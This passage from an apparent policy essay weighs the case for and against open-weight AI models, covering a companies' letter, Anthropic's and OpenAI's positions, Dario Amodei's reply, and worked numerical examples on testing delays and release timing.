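OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework. OpenAI then signed the letter, after the first group of companies, but The Decoder relays claims that it kept lobbying against open weights.

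Anthropic didn't sign. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, wrote that the company had made much the same case in June, when Washington restricted the company's own model. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

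Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret, so it makes little difference whether Chinese companies publish theirs. Amodei therefore wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. To address the risk of cyber and biological attacks, Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too.

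Amodei agrees with the letter about access and competition but disputes its claims about safety. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so giving both sides the same model wouldn't make them equal. This is a good objection to the general claim that openness helps defenders, but it applies less to cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours.

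Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that strict rules for open models could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic stands to gain from chip controls and action on distillation, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Its testing proposal would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, which reduces the burden on small developers but not on a follower close to the frontier. The law firm Mishcon found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but thought restricting access might favour large companies and still fail to stop sophisticated attackers.

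### Cheap rivals and the race between leaders

Open-weight followers could affect the leaders' safety work in two opposite ways. Their low prices could reduce the money available for safety and push the leaders to release models after less testing. They could also reduce the reward for leading, which would give everyone less reason to race.

An invented example shows how either could be right. Let the expected cost of an extra month of testing be

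r × V

where V is the value of staying ahead and r is how much the delay raises the chance of losing the lead. If V is $10 billion and r is 5 percent, the month costs $500 million. Now a strong open model appears. The lead is worth only $4 billion, because customers have a cheap alternative, but r rises to 15 percent because the follower is close behind. The month now costs $600 million, so the leader is under more pressure to skip it. If V had fallen to $2 billion, the cost would be $300 million and the pressure would be lower than before.

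The evidence for the pessimistic prediction is thin. Taboga observes that American laboratories answered Kimi K3 with rapid product releases, but they may have already planned these, and a quick launch doesn't prove that testing was shorter. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, so competition hadn't yet forced it to cut safety spending. To test the prediction, we would need to know how long each leader tested its models and how much it spent on safety before and after Kimi K3. Followers can also cause a leader to spend more on security, as Anthropic did to guard against distillation, although much of that spending protects the company's business.

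*AI could end up too cheap to control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a Vox article, makes the optimistic prediction that companies will have less reason to spend so much on leading if followers can catch up cheaply. Investors had expected the enormous cost of frontier models to keep competitors out, and without that barrier, leading may bring only small profits. But investors still valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each, and Anthropic's computing commitments run for years. A company with such large fixed bills may race harder when its profits shrink. The prediction is more plausible for investors deciding whether to fund new projects several years from now. It applies least to governments, which may want the strongest model for military reasons even if nobody can make money from it.

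### The safety case for openness

Open weights let outside researchers do experiments that a closed model's API doesn't allow, such as examining the model's internal calculations, retraining it, or repeating a test years later on the same version. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, for example, needed to retrain models to find out whether filtering out dangerous knowledge would last. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Some of this work needs only small models, so it doesn't justify publishing every frontier model, but results from small models may not hold for large ones.

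The letter's signatories compare this scrutiny with that of open-source software, where many people can find and repair mistakes. The comparison holds better for finding problems than for repairing them. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, and users can install the correction. Researchers can also discover dangerous behaviour in an open model, but nobody can read billions of weights like lines of code, and repairing the behaviour usually takes more training.

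Openness can also limit the power of a few companies and governments. A hospital with its own copy of a model is protected from a supplier's or a government's orders, but it still can't train the next model. Open weights spread the use of existing AI much more than the ability to advance it, so they do little to address Amodei's fear of a government having the strongest model.

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one, so waiting may be better despite these benefits. Suppose that publishing a harmless model has a value of 10 and publishing a dangerous one has a value of -50. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, publishing it now has an expected value of 4. Waiting for more tests reduces the value of a harmless model to 8, but the tests catch half of the dangerous models before release, which raises the expected value to 4.7. At a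 5 percent chance of danger, the expected value is 7 for publishing now and about 6.4 for waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above about 7 percent. Waiting would be less worthwhile if the tests rarely found anything.

The signatories and Anthropic both support testing, but they disagree about what to do while the results are uncertain. The letter favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests to resolve the uncertainty before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm can work for a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it after the first serious case. With an open model, whose released copies the developer cannot withdraw, the same evidence can lead to little more than stricter rules for later releases.
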